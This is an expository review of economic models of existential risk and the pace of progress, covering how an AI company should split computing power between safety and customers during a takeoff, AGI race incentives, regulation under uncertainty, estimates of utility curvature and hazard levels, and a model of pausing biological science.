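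The regulator in this model tries to minimise catastrophe risk while limiting how many services customers lose. In the main example, customers can lose at most 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during a full-speed takeoff, or about two months' worth. The table gives delays in brackets and also shows a much larger limit.

| Source of computing power for extra safety research | Risk, customers lose up to 11.5% | Risk, customers lose up to 69.1% |
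|---|---|---|
| Customers, same share throughout | 57.7% (none) | 31.2% (none) |
| Customers, mostly early | 51.0% (none) | 30.0% (none) |
| Customers and capability research, if customers can use the freed computing power after the takeoff | 51.0% (almost none) | 21.1% (2.8 months) |
| Customers and capability research, if they cannot | 50.1% (0.5 months) | 14.5% (5.1 months) |

With the smaller limit, redirecting computing power accounts for nearly all of the fall from 75 percent, and slowing development contributes less than one percentage point. Slowing becomes useful once customers have given up a lot of their services, because each further cut then hurts them more.

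Taking computing power from capability research reduces risk more per unit, about 25 percent more in the main example, because the delay also gives safety knowledge more time to build up. But customers wait longer for the finished AI and for the computing power that capability research will free up when it ends. If safety research were less than about 16 percent as productive as in the scenario, slowing down would lose its safety advantage, because the risk from longer exposure to existing models would outweigh the benefit of the extra learning.

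The answer also depends on how the company already divides its computing power. If more than 64 percent goes to capability research, a small cut there causes little delay, and capability research becomes the better source even with the smaller limit. Gan calculates from Anthropic's accounts that at least 73 percent of its spending on computing power in the first half of 2026 did not go to serving paying customers. This suggests that Anthropic should slow its capability research, but that share also covers free users and internal use, so the research share could be below 64 percent.

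Some safety research also makes AI more capable. When Gan allows for this, a regulator who has to fix the shares in advance does noticeably worse than one who knows how strong the effect is. With the smaller limit on lost services, the difference in catastrophe risk can reach 5.9 percentage points if customers can use the freed computing power later. Without this side effect, not knowing how productive safety research is raises the risk by at most 0.15 points.

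### Whether safety's share should rise or fall

In the models of Jones and Aschenbrenner, a society with γ above 1 moves a growing share of its resources into safety as it gets richer. Gan finds that during the takeoff, by contrast, safety should receive the most computing power relative to customers at the beginning.

Let i be the customers' share of computing power. If the regulator is free to adjust both shares, the best ratio of safety to customers changes at the rate

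d log(s/i)/dt = 2g_σ − 2δ/X − G + 2r − μḞ.

Here g_σ is the growth rate of safety research's productivity, X is the cumulative risk still ahead, G is the growth rate of computing power, r is the discount rate, and μḞ is the rate at which better models improve customer services. The term δ/X appears because less risk remains for later knowledge to reduce. G and μḞ appear because a given share of computing power becomes more valuable to customers as the total grows and the models improve.

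The ratio should rise only if

g_σ > δ/X + G/2 − r + μḞ/2.

In the scenario, G/2 − r alone is 5.5 percent a month, so the productivity of safety research would have to grow faster than that. If this productivity rises with AI capability, it also has to more than triple over the whole takeoff. Bostrom's burst of safety progress might be fast enough, but nobody has measured such a burst.

If productivity stays constant, the ratio should fall by at least 10 percent a month. Under the best customer-funded policy Gan finds, safety starts with more than a third of all computing power and falls to its usual 5 percent once capability is halfway to its final level, which doesn't happen until month 15 of 18. So "early" in this model means before the last few months, when capability and danger both rise very quickly.

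According to Gan, the difference from the growth models arises partly because the limit on lost services gives a unit of services the same weight at every date, whereas in the growth models people care less about extra consumption as they become richer. Customers do get less from each additional unit of computing power, but their benefit follows a square-root formula, which corresponds to γ = 1/2. That value is also too low for growing wealth to favour safety in Jones's models.

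The model also assumes that safety learning depends on the share of computing power devoted to it, not the amount. After total computing power doubles, a 5 percent share produces no more safety knowledge than before, while customers with a constant share receive twice as much computing power. If safety research benefited from the larger amount as customers do, this reason for starting early would disappear.

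Finally, the model assumes that all danger ends with the takeoff, so safety knowledge loses its value as the takeoff approaches. If danger continues afterward, the share should still fall, but more slowly. The assumption has a much larger effect on the level of risk. In one of Gan's tests where danger continues after the takeoff, a fixed policy funded by customers leaves a 99 percent chance of catastrophe.

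The growth models cover centuries in which people become much richer, while a takeoff lasts about 18 months. A society could therefore sensibly concentrate its safety research early in a takeoff and, if it survived, still spend a larger share of its income on safety in each later century.

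## Unknown dangers and competing developers

The planner in the growth models knows the hazard function and makes every decision. Real governments have to regulate technologies whose dangers nobody has measured, and the companies that develop them compete with one another. Even Gan's model of pauses and safety research has a fixed limit on delay instead of a rival who could respond. Governments may also do less for safety than the planner would.

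### Learning by waiting

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a new technology that improves faster than the old one but may turn out to be harmful. Each sector of the economy can switch to it at any time. If the technology is harmful, a disaster reveals this at a random date. Sectors that already use it then suffer damage every year, and some of them can never switch back. Civilisation survives, so the disaster is milder than an existential catastrophe.

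Let p be the probability that the technology is harmful, given that no disaster has happened yet, and let λ be the yearly rate at which the disaster strikes if it is. (This λ has nothing to do with the number of researchers.) By Bayes' rule,

dp/dt = −λp(1 − p).

Every year without a disaster is some evidence that the technology is safe. In the paper's example, the probability that the technology is harmful, p, starts at 20 percent, and a harmful technology has a hazard rate, λ, of 5 percent a year. The expected hazard, λp, is therefore 1 percent a year at first, 0.42 percent after twenty years and 0.06 percent after sixty. It falls because a harmful technology would probably have caused a disaster by then, even though the technology itself has become no safer. Cumulative risk is 0.22, which corresponds to the 80 percent chance that the technology was harmless all along. A hazard rate can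 therefore fall fast enough to allow permanent survival just because people were initially unsure of the danger.

In the example, a sector should switch when the yearly gain exceeds the expected loss:

Q_N − Q_O > λpη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (d − 1)·Q_N/(ρ − g_N)].

Q_N and Q_O are the sector's output with the new and the old technology, g_N and g_O are their growth rates, and ρ is the discount rate. After a disaster, there is a probability η that the sector cannot switch back to the old technology, and the yearly damage is d times the sector's output. The bracket is the total loss for a sector that cannot switch back, which is all future output from the old technology plus the amount by which the damage exceeds the output of the new one.

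As the technology improves and p falls, one sector after another passes this test, starting with those where a disaster would do the least damage. Gradual adoption lets society gain some of the benefits while learning whether the remaining sectors should adopt the technology too. The best path below assumes a discount rate of 4 percent, old technology that grows at 2 percent, η = 1/2 and damage between one and five times output.

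| Year | Chance that the technology is harmful | Sectors using it, if it grows at 2.6% | Sectors using it, if it grows at 3.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 0 | under 1% |
| 20 | 8.4% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5.3% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3.3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2.0% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1.2% | 100% | 100% |

The faster-growing technology is worth using earlier in the safest sectors, but it should spread more slowly to the rest. The slower spread is justified partly because damage grows with the technology's power. At a discount rate of 4 percent, the present value of permanent damage is 71 times its first year's amount if the damage grows at 2.6 percent a year, and 500 times if it grows at 3.8 percent. Most of the benefits also lie far in the future, so a few years' delay loses relatively little of their value.

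This result requires a disaster worse than losing everything the technology produces. If the damage only cancels the sector's output (d = 1), g_N disappears from the right side of the condition, and faster growth makes earlier adoption optimal. Acemoglu and Lensman find the same when damage is small. If all sectors switched at once and a disaster then killed everyone, output would end but nobody would suffer further damage, so d would again equal 1. The argument therefore applies better to lasting harm that people survive than to extinction.

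It also supports slowing the use of the new technology rather than research, because the technology improves at the same rate whether or not anyone uses it.

Private firms adopt the technology too quickly in this model because they bear only part of the damage. In the example, a firm whose technology would do damage worth four times its output considers only half of that damage. All sectors then switch by about year 30 instead of year 43 if the technology grows at 2.6 percent, and by year 40 instead of year 59 if it grows at 3.8 percent. They may also switch in the wrong order. For example, disinformation made with AI could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies. A uniform tax would delay adoption without changing the order. A government could instead tax each sector for the expected damage that its firms ignore, or keep the technology out of the most dangerous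 sectors until a certain date.

### Learning by using

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns equally fast whether or not it uses the technology. They consider this reasonable because people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption, but they accept that society might learn more by using the technology early.

Joshua Gans studied the same problem in a 2025 article, *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, class it as a model of learning by doing, in which information comes from using the technology. This can reverse the case for delay, because if only use reveals the harm, a technology with a 20 percent chance of being harmful still has a 20 percent chance after decades of waiting. Trying it in a twentieth of the economy limits exposure to the danger and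 may show whether the rest can use it safely. But a trial is safer than full use only if small harms appear before large ones, since otherwise the first sign of danger could be the catastrophe itself.

Koh and Sanguanmoo allow for both kinds of learning. In their model, a firm decides how far to scale up a technology that is either good or bad for society, and it can never scale back down. The firm and a regulator learn more as the scale increases and as time passes, and some side effects become visible only after the technology has been scaled up and time has passed. The firm may know more than the regulator. It also has more to gain from success, or less to lose from harm, than society does. The regulator doesn't know how much extra information the firm has or how far the firm's interests differ from society's.

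The solution is an adaptive speed limit. Using only what she knows, the regulator works out how fast she would scale up the technology if she controlled it herself. That path sets the maximum scale at each date, and she revises it as she learns more. The firm can scale up more slowly without penalty, but never faster.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no policy guarantees a better result in the worst case than the speed limit. If the firm knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, she can do no better than choose the path herself. The speed limit always achieves at least that much. If the firm scales up as fast as the limit allows, society gets the path the regulator would have chosen. The firm is keener on the technology than society is, so if it holds back, society benefits from the caution too.

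Other policies can offer the same guarantee. In an earlier model with learning by doing alone, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) recommends a fixed tax on research up to a hard quota. But if the technology has a finite number of possible levels, only the speed limit both offers the guarantee and is time-consistent, meaning the regulator never has a reason to abandon it halfway.

The proof does not establish how strict the limit should be. "Worst case" refers to what the firm knows and wants, so the regulator still needs her own estimate of how likely the technology is to be bad. If she thinks the danger is small, the limit may never slow the firm down. Koh and Sanguanmoo think, in hindsight, that the 2023 call for a pause on large AI experiments was premature. Their model also has only one firm, so no competitor can overtake it while it obeys the limit.

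### Racing at a loss

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model several firms that race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Each firm divides its limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises the firm's chance of being first, while safety lowers the risk of doom but delays AGI's arrival. When the same total resources are divided among more firms, each firm puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives earlier and is more likely to cause doom.

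Above a critical number of firms, AGI has a negative expected value for the firms that build it, but they race anyway. UChicago Harris (2026), where two of the economists work, reports their explanation that doom would affect a firm whether or not it had taken part. Suppose that AGI is worth 100 to the winner, and that there is a 30 percent chance of doom, in which case every firm loses 20. With five firms, each expects to gain 0.7 × 100/5 − 0.3 × 20 = 8. With twenty firms, each expects to lose 2.5, but it would expect to lose 6 if it dropped out while the others carried on, so it stays in.

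Giving every firm more resources raises the risk of doom when there are more firms than the critical number, but can lower it when there are fewer, because firms put some of the resources into safety. A cap on computing power could therefore make a race safer if it has many firms and more dangerous if it has few.

Mergers could reduce risk by shifting resources from speed to safety and by bringing the number of firms below the cutoff. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. A firm that credibly commits to moving slowly can also lead its rivals to slow down, which may leave all of them better off. A cautious public project could have a similar effect. AI companies therefore have a selfish reason to support regulation, since an industry-wide rule relieves each of them of the pressure to keep up.

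In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), an earlier model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, each team has a fixed level of skill and chooses a safety level, s, the probability that its AI will be safe. The team with the highest skill minus s wins. A safe AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the others, where e measures the enmity between teams. A catastrophe leaves everyone with 0. The model has no resources to divide and no arrival date.

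Suppose the teams know one another's skill and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the second team expects s(1 − e) from losing. To win, it has to choose a safety level below s − Δ, which is worthwhile if s − Δ is greater than s(1 − e). The leader can therefore choose a safety level of at most Δ/e without giving the second team a reason to overtake it. With a lead of 0.2, the risk of catastrophe is 80 percent if losers get nothing (e = 1) and 20 percent if they get three quarters of the winner's benefit (e = 0.25).

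In both models, the prize for arriving first reduces safety. But Armstrong and his co-authors treat a catastrophe as no worse for a team than getting nothing, so no team expects to lose from the arrival of AI. Their model therefore has no counterpart to the cutoff. Since skill is fixed, it also cannot show whether better-funded teams would be safer.

### Does danger deter a race?

Two other models give opposite results on whether more danger makes developers hold back. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms face a risk of disaster whenever their technology is ahead of a slowly rising safety threshold. If that risk is low, they cannot sustain a permanent agreement to keep their technology level with the threshold. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), firms deploy AI at an expected loss under a wider range of conditions when the risk is higher.

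Whether a developer should join a race to build AI depends largely on what happens to the loser. Suppose a developer who joins has an even chance of winning, and the race ends in catastrophe with probability p. If the developer stays out, a rival builds the AI alone, with a 5 percent risk of catastrophe. Let winning be worth 1 and catastrophe 0. If losing is also worth 0, racing is better unless catastrophe is certain. If losing is worth 0.8, staying out is worth 0.76 and racing is worth 0.9 × (1 − p), so the developer should race only if p is below about 16 percent. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* assumes something close to the first case, since coming second in its model means certain doom.

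Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much a race speeds up development. In this model, the 18-month takeoff with a 75 percent risk results from a race between three companies. If every company had to devote the same share of its computing power to capability research, chosen to maximise their joint payoff, the takeoff would last 69 months and the risk would be 4.1 percent. If the companies still raced but each had to use 25 percent of its computing power for safety, the risk would fall only to 53.6 percent.

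At the racing pace, another month of delay would reduce cumulative risk by 0.083. Impatience alone would make a company refuse the delay only if it reduced risk by less than 0.0025. Because each company counts only a third of the danger it creates, this threshold rises to 0.0075, still far below 0.083. Gan attributes the rest of the gap to competition for first place, but sets the strength of this competition at whatever level makes the companies choose the assumed 18-month pace, rather than measuring it independently. If the risk at full speed were below about 12 percent, no level of competition would produce that pace.

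When one company slows down in Gan's model, its rivals slow only part of the way, so the industry gains much less safety than it would from a common rule. In principle, companies would slow to the common pace without a rule if they all published their research immediately, because nobody could get ahead, but they actually publish late and withhold some findings.

### When policy falls short

Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that faster growth typically raises risk only if policy fails badly or speed is dangerous in itself. Shulman and Thornley argue that governments spend too little on preventing catastrophes even by standard cost-benefit analysis, which gives no special weight to distant generations. They estimate that spending $400 billion would lower the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, which would save about 330,000 expected lives in the United States alone. That is $1.2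 million per life, far less than the $10 million at which American agencies value one. The spending would be worthwhile even if it reduced risk by only an eighth as much, though the estimate of risk reduction is a judgment.

Underspending does not by itself mean that slower progress would be safer. If policy depends only on the level of technology, each level has a fixed hazard, even if governments choose the policy badly. The earlier argument about state risk then still applies, so acceleration cannot reduce the chance of permanent survival. A temporary slowdown can improve that chance only if safety improves partly with time itself and policy responds too weakly to technology.

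In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's hazard function, a one percent advance in technology lowers the hazard only if society cuts the share it consumes by more than α/β percent. With their values of α = 1 and β = 2, this threshold is 0.5 percent. The optimal cut, with γ = 1.5, is 0.6 percent, so if society makes less than five sixths of the optimal cut, the hazard rises.

The table shows the results if the hazard starts at 0.1 percent a year and also falls by 0.5 percent a year for reasons unrelated to technology, such as slowly improving diplomacy.

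| Cut in the share consumed per 1% advance | Share consumed once technology is 100 times as advanced | Chance of permanent survival, 2% growth | Chance of permanent survival, 1% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% (optimal in the original model) | 6% | 89.5% | 86.7% |
| 0.5% | 10% | 81.9% | 81.9% |
| 0.45% | 13% | 71.7% | 77.9% |
| 0.4% | 16% | 36.8% | 71.7% |
| 0.3% | 25% | 0 | 36.8% |

In the fourth row, society eventually gives up 84 percent of its potential consumption for safety, which few people would call an extreme policy failure, yet halving the growth rate still nearly doubles its chance of survival. This result depends on safety being expensive. If β is 86, as Shulman and Thornley's estimate suggests, then after a hundredfold advance society would have to give up only about 5 percent of its consumption to reach the threshold and about 8 percent to follow the optimal policy. Falling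 short would then be a much clearer failure, although the first $400 billion may well buy more safety per dollar than later spending.

Acceleration can also raise risk when the policy failure is temporary. Suppose governments ignore the danger until a reform on a fixed date, after which policy depends only on the level of technology. If all technology arrives one year earlier, the world avoids this year's hazard, but the technology that was due in the first year after the reform now arrives before it, without regulation. Acceleration therefore raises cumulative risk if the hazard that the reform would have removed in its first year is greater than this year's hazard.

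For example, a hazard that starts at 0.1 percent a year and grows by 2 percent annually reaches 0.27 percent after fifty years. A reform that halves the hazard at that point removes about 0.14 percentage points, more than today's hazard, so acceleration makes catastrophe more likely. If the same reform came after twenty years, it would remove only about 0.07 points, so acceleration would make catastrophe less likely. If the reform instead came when technology or income reached a certain level, faster growth would also bring the reform forward, and acceleration would lower the risk however late the reform came.

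## What the evidence says about the models' assumptions

Whether faster progress raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe in these models depends on a few parameters. Economists have estimated one of them, the curvature of utility γ, for decades. Estimates of the strength of safety measures and the size of today's hazard are based mostly on judgment. Nobody has measured how much danger would remain if technology stopped advancing, or how the danger of new discoveries changes with the pace of discovery.

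### How quickly extra consumption loses value

One way to estimate γ is to measure how saving responds to interest rates. Higher rates give people a reason to consume less now and more later, but they will hardly do so if extra consumption loses value quickly. In the standard formula, the strength of this response is 1/γ. Robert Hall concluded from American data in 1988 that the response was unlikely to be much above 0.1, which implies a γ of about 10 or more. Aschenbrenner also cites research on asset prices as evidence for a γ above 1.

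Studies of working hours give lower values. If extra consumption loses value quickly, people whose wages rise should prefer more free time. Raj Chetty's 2006 study used 33 sets of estimates of how hours respond to wages and income, and found an average γ of about 1. Values above 2 would require people to cut their hours more sharply after a raise than any of those estimates showed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Chetty in support of γ above 1, but his result is stronger evidence against very high values than for values above 1.

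Estimates of the value of life provide a more direct test, because the models rely on richer people paying more for safety. In Jones's formula, when income rises by one percent, the dollar value of a year of life rises by γ + 1/v percent, where v is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. With v at 6 and γ at 1.5, the rise is about 1.7 percent. Dora Costa and Matthew Kahn found a rise of 1.5 to 1.7 percent for the United States between 1940 and 1980, which fits a γ of 1.3 to 1.5. Kip Viscusi and Joseph Aldy found only 0.5 to 0.6 percent in a 2003 review of studies from many countries, which would put γ well below 1. Costa and Kahn's estimate is probably the better guide because, like the models, it follows a society as it grows richer, but it covers only four decades in one country.

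Societies' spending also fits a γ above 1. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, notes that health has taken a growing share of both spending and research, and that the cost of complying with major health, safety and environmental rules has risen sharply since 1970. These trends are only correlations. Most of this money also protects individuals, and a society that spends heavily on hospitals may still neglect engineered pandemics.

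Values of γ modestly above 1 are therefore reasonable, though values just below 1 are also possible. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main model, if γ is 1 or below, even an optimal safety policy would not make permanent survival possible. The models also assume that γ stays the same for people dozens of times richer than anyone in the data, and nobody knows whether it would.

### Whether danger grows faster than safety

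Aschenbrenner argues from history that ε, which measures how strongly consumption raises the hazard in his model, is larger than β, which measures how strongly safety goods lower it. Over the past century, world output grew many times over, and nuclear weapons, climate change and genetic engineering arguably made civilisation much less safe. If the share of output spent on safety did not fall, ε must be larger than β for the formula to fit this history.

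Aschenbrenner could not find good data on safety spending. He infers that the share spent on safety rose, because nuclear disarmament, climate policy and AI safety research all began within the past century. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Toby Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020. They think this figure greatly understates safety effort, since it leaves out the cost of regulation and work aimed mainly at preventing smaller disasters.

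Even if the argument is right, it does little to establish the size of the gap between ε and β. If the human-made hazard had grown a thousandfold while the economy grew a hundredfold, with safety's share constant, ε − β would be 1.5. With that gap and the research returns in Aschenbrenner's simulation, continued population growth would make catastrophe certain in his model unless β were above 0.83. It seems more likely that the danger rose in jumps, above all with nuclear weapons, and that no constant exponent describes it.

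The outcome also depends on how much technology eventually improves when the number of researchers rises by one percent. Aschenbrenner cites a range of 0.5 to 2 percent from Charles Jones and Paul Romer, and more recent work that suggests the lower end. If the improvement is 0.5 percent, an ε of 0.5 and any β below a third would make catastrophe certain in his model, a case he calls "surprisingly possible." His simulation uses ε = 0.4 and β = 0.3, which allow survival anywhere in the range, but he chose these values for illustration.

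These estimates cover research in the economy as a whole, and safety research might give different returns. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* raises Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that the work of building an unsafe AI is easier to divide among many people than the work of building a safe one. If so, equal increases in staff would speed up work on unsafe AI more than work on safe AI.

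### How much safety money can buy

Shulman and Thornley's estimate implies a β of about 87 in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, where β applies to the share of potential consumption that society uses. Trammell and Aschenbrenner compare the proposed $400 billion with ten years of world consumption, worth about $626 trillion today. The spending would take 0.064 percent of that consumption and remove 5.4 percent of the risk.

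The calculation depends only on the proportion of the risk that the money removes, not on the level of risk. But a β of 87 cannot hold across the whole range of spending, because giving up 5 percent of consumption would then remove almost 99 percent of the hazard.

The estimate gives better support to the weaker claim that safety spending has diminishing returns. It implies that spending the first 0.064 percent of consumption on safety removes a share of the risk about 85 times as large. Since spending cannot remove more than all of the risk, later spending must achieve less per dollar. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say this holds if the estimate is correct to within three orders of magnitude. By their own figures, the margin for error is smaller, though still large, because the argument fails if the money is less than about 1/85 as effective as Shulman and Thornley think.

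In Aschenbrenner's simulation, 5 percent of workers are in safety, so moving one percent of consumption workers there raises the output of safety goods by 19 percent, which lowers the hazard by about 6 percent. The corresponding reduction in the hazard is 2 percent in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation and about 87 percent on Shulman and Thornley's estimate, if that estimate is scaled up proportionally. These differences matter because a society needs much less political will to survive if it can reduce risk with few resources.

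### How high the hazard is today

Of the models' assumptions, the natural hazard is the best known. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues base their upper bound of one in 870,000 a year on how long humans have already survived. The genus *Homo* has existed for about two million years and would have had only a 10 percent chance of lasting that long at that hazard, so the true figure is probably lower. The survival of other mammal species supports a similar bound.

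The same method provides very little information about human-made danger. Superpowers have been able to fight a nuclear war for only about 77 years. By the same 10 percent standard, surviving that long rules out only average hazards above 3 percent a year. The chance of surviving those years is 93 percent at a hazard of 0.1 percent a year and 99 percent at 0.01 percent, so our survival hardly helps to choose between these two rates.

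Caution is also warranted because engineered pandemics and advanced AI were not possible for most of those 77 years, and because anyone alive to look back will always find that humanity survived.

The usual benchmark for extinction risk, 0.1 percent a year, comes from the Stern Review, a 2006 report on the economics of climate change for the British government. Nicholas Stern used it to discount future welfare for the chance that later generations will not exist, but he assumed the figure rather than measuring it. Economists have since repeated it so often that it looks better established than it is.

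Other estimates of the risk come from people's judgment. Ord's personal estimate is a one in six chance of existential catastrophe over the next century, including a one in ten chance from AI. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, specialists and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting short-term events) debated the risks in groups and revised their forecasts.

| Estimate | As stated | Average per year |
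|---|---|---|
| Natural extinction | below 1 in 870,000 a year | below 0.0001% |
| Stern Review, assumed | 0.1% a year | 0.1% |
| Ord, all causes | 1 in 6 over a century | 0.18% |
| Ord, without AI | 1 in 15 over a century | 0.07% |
| Tournament specialists, extinction | 6% by 2100 | 0.08% |
| Tournament superforecasters, extinction | 1% by 2100 | 0.01% |

The estimates of human-made risk differ by a factor of more than ten, even though the tournament gave both groups time to persuade each other. The estimates also cover slightly different events, since Ord counts catastrophes that leave survivors. The range is even wider for AI alone, where the AI Futures Project's 75 percent for a single takeoff is far above the figures in most surveys of AI researchers.

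The size of the hazard matters more in some models than in others. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model of state risk, halving the hazard at every level of technology halves the benefit of acceleration but does not make it harmful. In Jones's models, the size of the hazard determines whether society should run a dangerous AI at all.

### How much danger would remain after a halt

The more important unknown for the effect of speed is how much of the hazard is state risk and how much is transition risk. One commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* illustrates the disagreement by imagining that growth stops for a thousand years. Aschenbrenner's model implies that the hazard would stay the same, but the commenter expects it to fall nearly to zero because nobody would be inventing dangerous technologies.

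The commenter starts from Ord's estimates, which imply about a 19 percent chance of a human-made catastrophe in the next century. The commenter then excludes AI and unforeseen dangers and lowers the risk from engineered pandemics, which leaves between 0.3 and 4 percent. Another participant replies that even a risk of 1 percent a century would eventually end civilisation. At that rate, civilisation would still have a 90 percent chance of lasting a thousand years.

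Trammell's reply separates today's hazard from the risk over the whole century. Most of Ord's figure comes from technologies that Ord expects later in the century, so stopping now would not cut today's hazard from 20 percent a century to 1 percent. Trammell supposes that today's hazard is 1 percent a century and guesses that most of it comes from sources such as existing nuclear stockpiles and climate instability, not from current research. Stopping growth might then lower it only to 0.8 percent. He later explained that he got this figure by simply taking "most" to mean 80 percent.

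The guess is plausible for nuclear weapons, but it is unclear whether it holds for AI or biotechnology, where most of the danger may be in the future. Even if 80 percent of today's hazard is state risk, the share could be quite different in 2040. Trammell also accepts that experiments can go wrong and that the model leaves this out.

The earlier formula for the safest growth rate shows what depends on the guess. With safety policy held fixed, slightly faster growth lowers cumulative risk if the state share of the hazard is above

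1 − 1/ζ.

If 80 percent of the hazard is state risk, which is Trammell's figure, present growth would be too fast only if ζ were above 5. If the share were only 20 percent, growth would be too fast at any ζ above 1.25. The table gives the safest growth rate, assuming technology now grows at 2 percent a year.

| State share of the hazard | Safest growth, ζ = 1.5 | Safest growth, ζ = 2 | Safest growth, ζ = 3 |
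|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8% | 4% | 2.5% |
| 20% | 1.3% | 1% | 1% |
| 5% | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% |

The recommendation is faster growth in every column of the first row and slower growth in every column of the second. No evidence yet rules out either row.

A halt might also affect safety research. Another participant in the discussion suggested that people who expect the hazard to vanish may be imagining that safety work continues while everything else stops. In that case, the hazard in Aschenbrenner's model could fall towards zero. The commenter replied that the argument depended mostly on the low danger of present technology, and that a halt after the invention of something more dangerous would be more worrying.

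### What would count as evidence about speed

We cannot infer ζ from the rise in the hazard because growth has long been steady. According to Clancy, American income per person has grown by around 2 percent a year since the 1950s.

Better evidence would come from laboratories that do similar work at different speeds. Suppose a field has ten accidents a year and then doubles its number of experiments, with the same technology and safety rules. Fourteen accidents a year would suggest a ζ of about 0.5, twenty a ζ of 1, and forty a ζ of 2.

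State risk can distort this test. If five of the original ten accidents came from stored samples, and the five from experiments quadrupled when research doubled, the total would rise to 25. Someone who attributed all the accidents to experiments would estimate a ζ of 1.3, although the true value for experiments was 2. A temporary ban on the experiments could help separate the two sources, since any accidents during the ban would come from things that already exist. False alarms in nuclear warning systems during years without new weapons would be similar evidence of state risk.

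In practice, laboratories often change their safety rules after an accident, and busy periods tend to come when the technology is changing. Small accidents may also follow a different pattern from catastrophes. A laboratory could handle a rush of routine experiments well and still miss the one that could cause a catastrophe. So even good accident data would give only a rough estimate of ζ for existential risk, but that would be better than assuming a value.

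### A pause in science before a dangerous era

Clancy, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, uses forecasts to assess whether faster science is worthwhile when it also brings new dangers closer. He focuses on biology because universities still do most of its fundamental research, so science funders can influence its pace, whereas private companies drive progress in AI. He worries that AI will also make biological weapons easier to develop, because the main obstacle has been laboratory skill, not access to materials.

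He compares a world in which science continues as usual with one in which it stops for one year. In his baseline, a time of perils begins in about 15 years, when small groups become able to engineer much deadlier viruses. From then on, everyone faces an additional yearly risk of death, d. The pause delays this period by a year but also delays improvements in income and health.

Clancy first explains the trade-off with a parent whose child will be born just as the time of perils begins. Without the pause, the child spends one more year at risk. If the child dies, the grandchild is never born, so the expected loss is 2dU, where U is the welfare of one life. The benefits of research spread slowly and reach only the grandchild, whose welfare rises by a fraction x through higher income and y through better health. The pause is worthwhile if

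2d > x + y.

He assumes that a year of science raises all later incomes by 0.25 percent. Utility is logarithmic (γ = 1), and a healthy year is worth 2 units of utility, so x is 0.125 percent. World life expectancy has been rising by about 0.34 years a year, and he attributes 56 percent of this to science, which makes y about 0.26 percent. The break-even value of d is then about 0.2 percent a year, compared with 0.12 percent in his preferred version of the full model.

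Clancy estimates d from the tournament's forecasts of an engineered pathogen that kills more than 1 percent of humanity within five years. The median superforecaster gave this a 1.5 percent chance by 2050, and the median specialist gave it 8 percent. Clancy converts these figures into yearly death rates by assuming how many people pandemics of each size would kill.

| Additional yearly risk in the time of perils | Superforecasters | Specialists |
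|---|---|---|
| Death of any one person, d | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
| Human extinction | 0.0002% | 0.0228% |

The superforecasters' figure for d is equivalent to an extra pandemic as deadly as Covid-19 was in 2021 about every 48 years, and the specialists' figure is equivalent to one about every two and a half years. Both are below the break-even value, so science should continue if the risk of extinction is ignored. The evidence that forecasters expect a time of perils is weak, as Clancy acknowledges, because only 14 of the specialists worked on biosecurity and the expected changes in risk are small compared with the disagreement among forecasters.

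Extinction risk can reverse the case for accelerating science, but whether it does depends as much on the value of the long-run future as on the forecasts. In one version of the model, the specialists' forecasts imply that it is better not to accelerate science if the future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare. The superforecasters' extinction risk is about 140 times lower, so the threshold would be more than 10,000 years. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters. But if the future were worth a million years of present welfare, even their figure would imply that an additional year in the time of perils loses two years of present welfare in expectation.

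### Why Clancy's model can favour a pause

Clancy's time of perils is a state risk, but a pause can reduce it, which differs from Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result. In Clancy's baseline, faster science brings forward the start of the dangerous period but not its end, so a one-year acceleration adds a year of danger.

Clancy assumes, rather than derives from the model, a 2 percent chance each year that the world changes so much that past trends no longer help to predict the effects of science. Transformative AI accounts for 1.6 percentage points of this, and extinction from other causes and a major economic break account for the rest. His baseline assumes that an earlier pause makes no difference to welfare after such a change.

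Clancy considers the possibility that science itself will eventually make engineered viruses less dangerous. Faster science would then also end the time of perils sooner, which would weaken the case for a pause. The tournament's forecasts imply a lower yearly risk from engineered pandemics after 2050, but the forecasters may have expected AI to transform the world by then, regardless of university research.

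A more selective policy would delay the dangerous research and let the rest continue. Clancy quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who argued in 1955 that useful and harmful techniques are too closely related for anyone "to separate the lions from the lambs." Von Neumann thought secrecy could hold back a technology for perhaps five years. Clancy responds that a delay of a few years could be valuable if transformative AI is near.

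The tournament's forecasts date from 2022, before ChatGPT. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, published a new survey on AI and biological risk. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent, or 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Tests suggested that AI had already reached that level by 2025, though most of the experts had expected it to take until after 2030.

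The new questions cover smaller epidemics, so their answers cannot directly replace Clancy's numbers. If the same fivefold increase applied to his d, the superforecasters' figure would be about 0.01 percent, still far below the break-even value of 0.12 percent. The specialists' figure would be about 0.19 percent, enough to favour a pause even without a risk of extinction.

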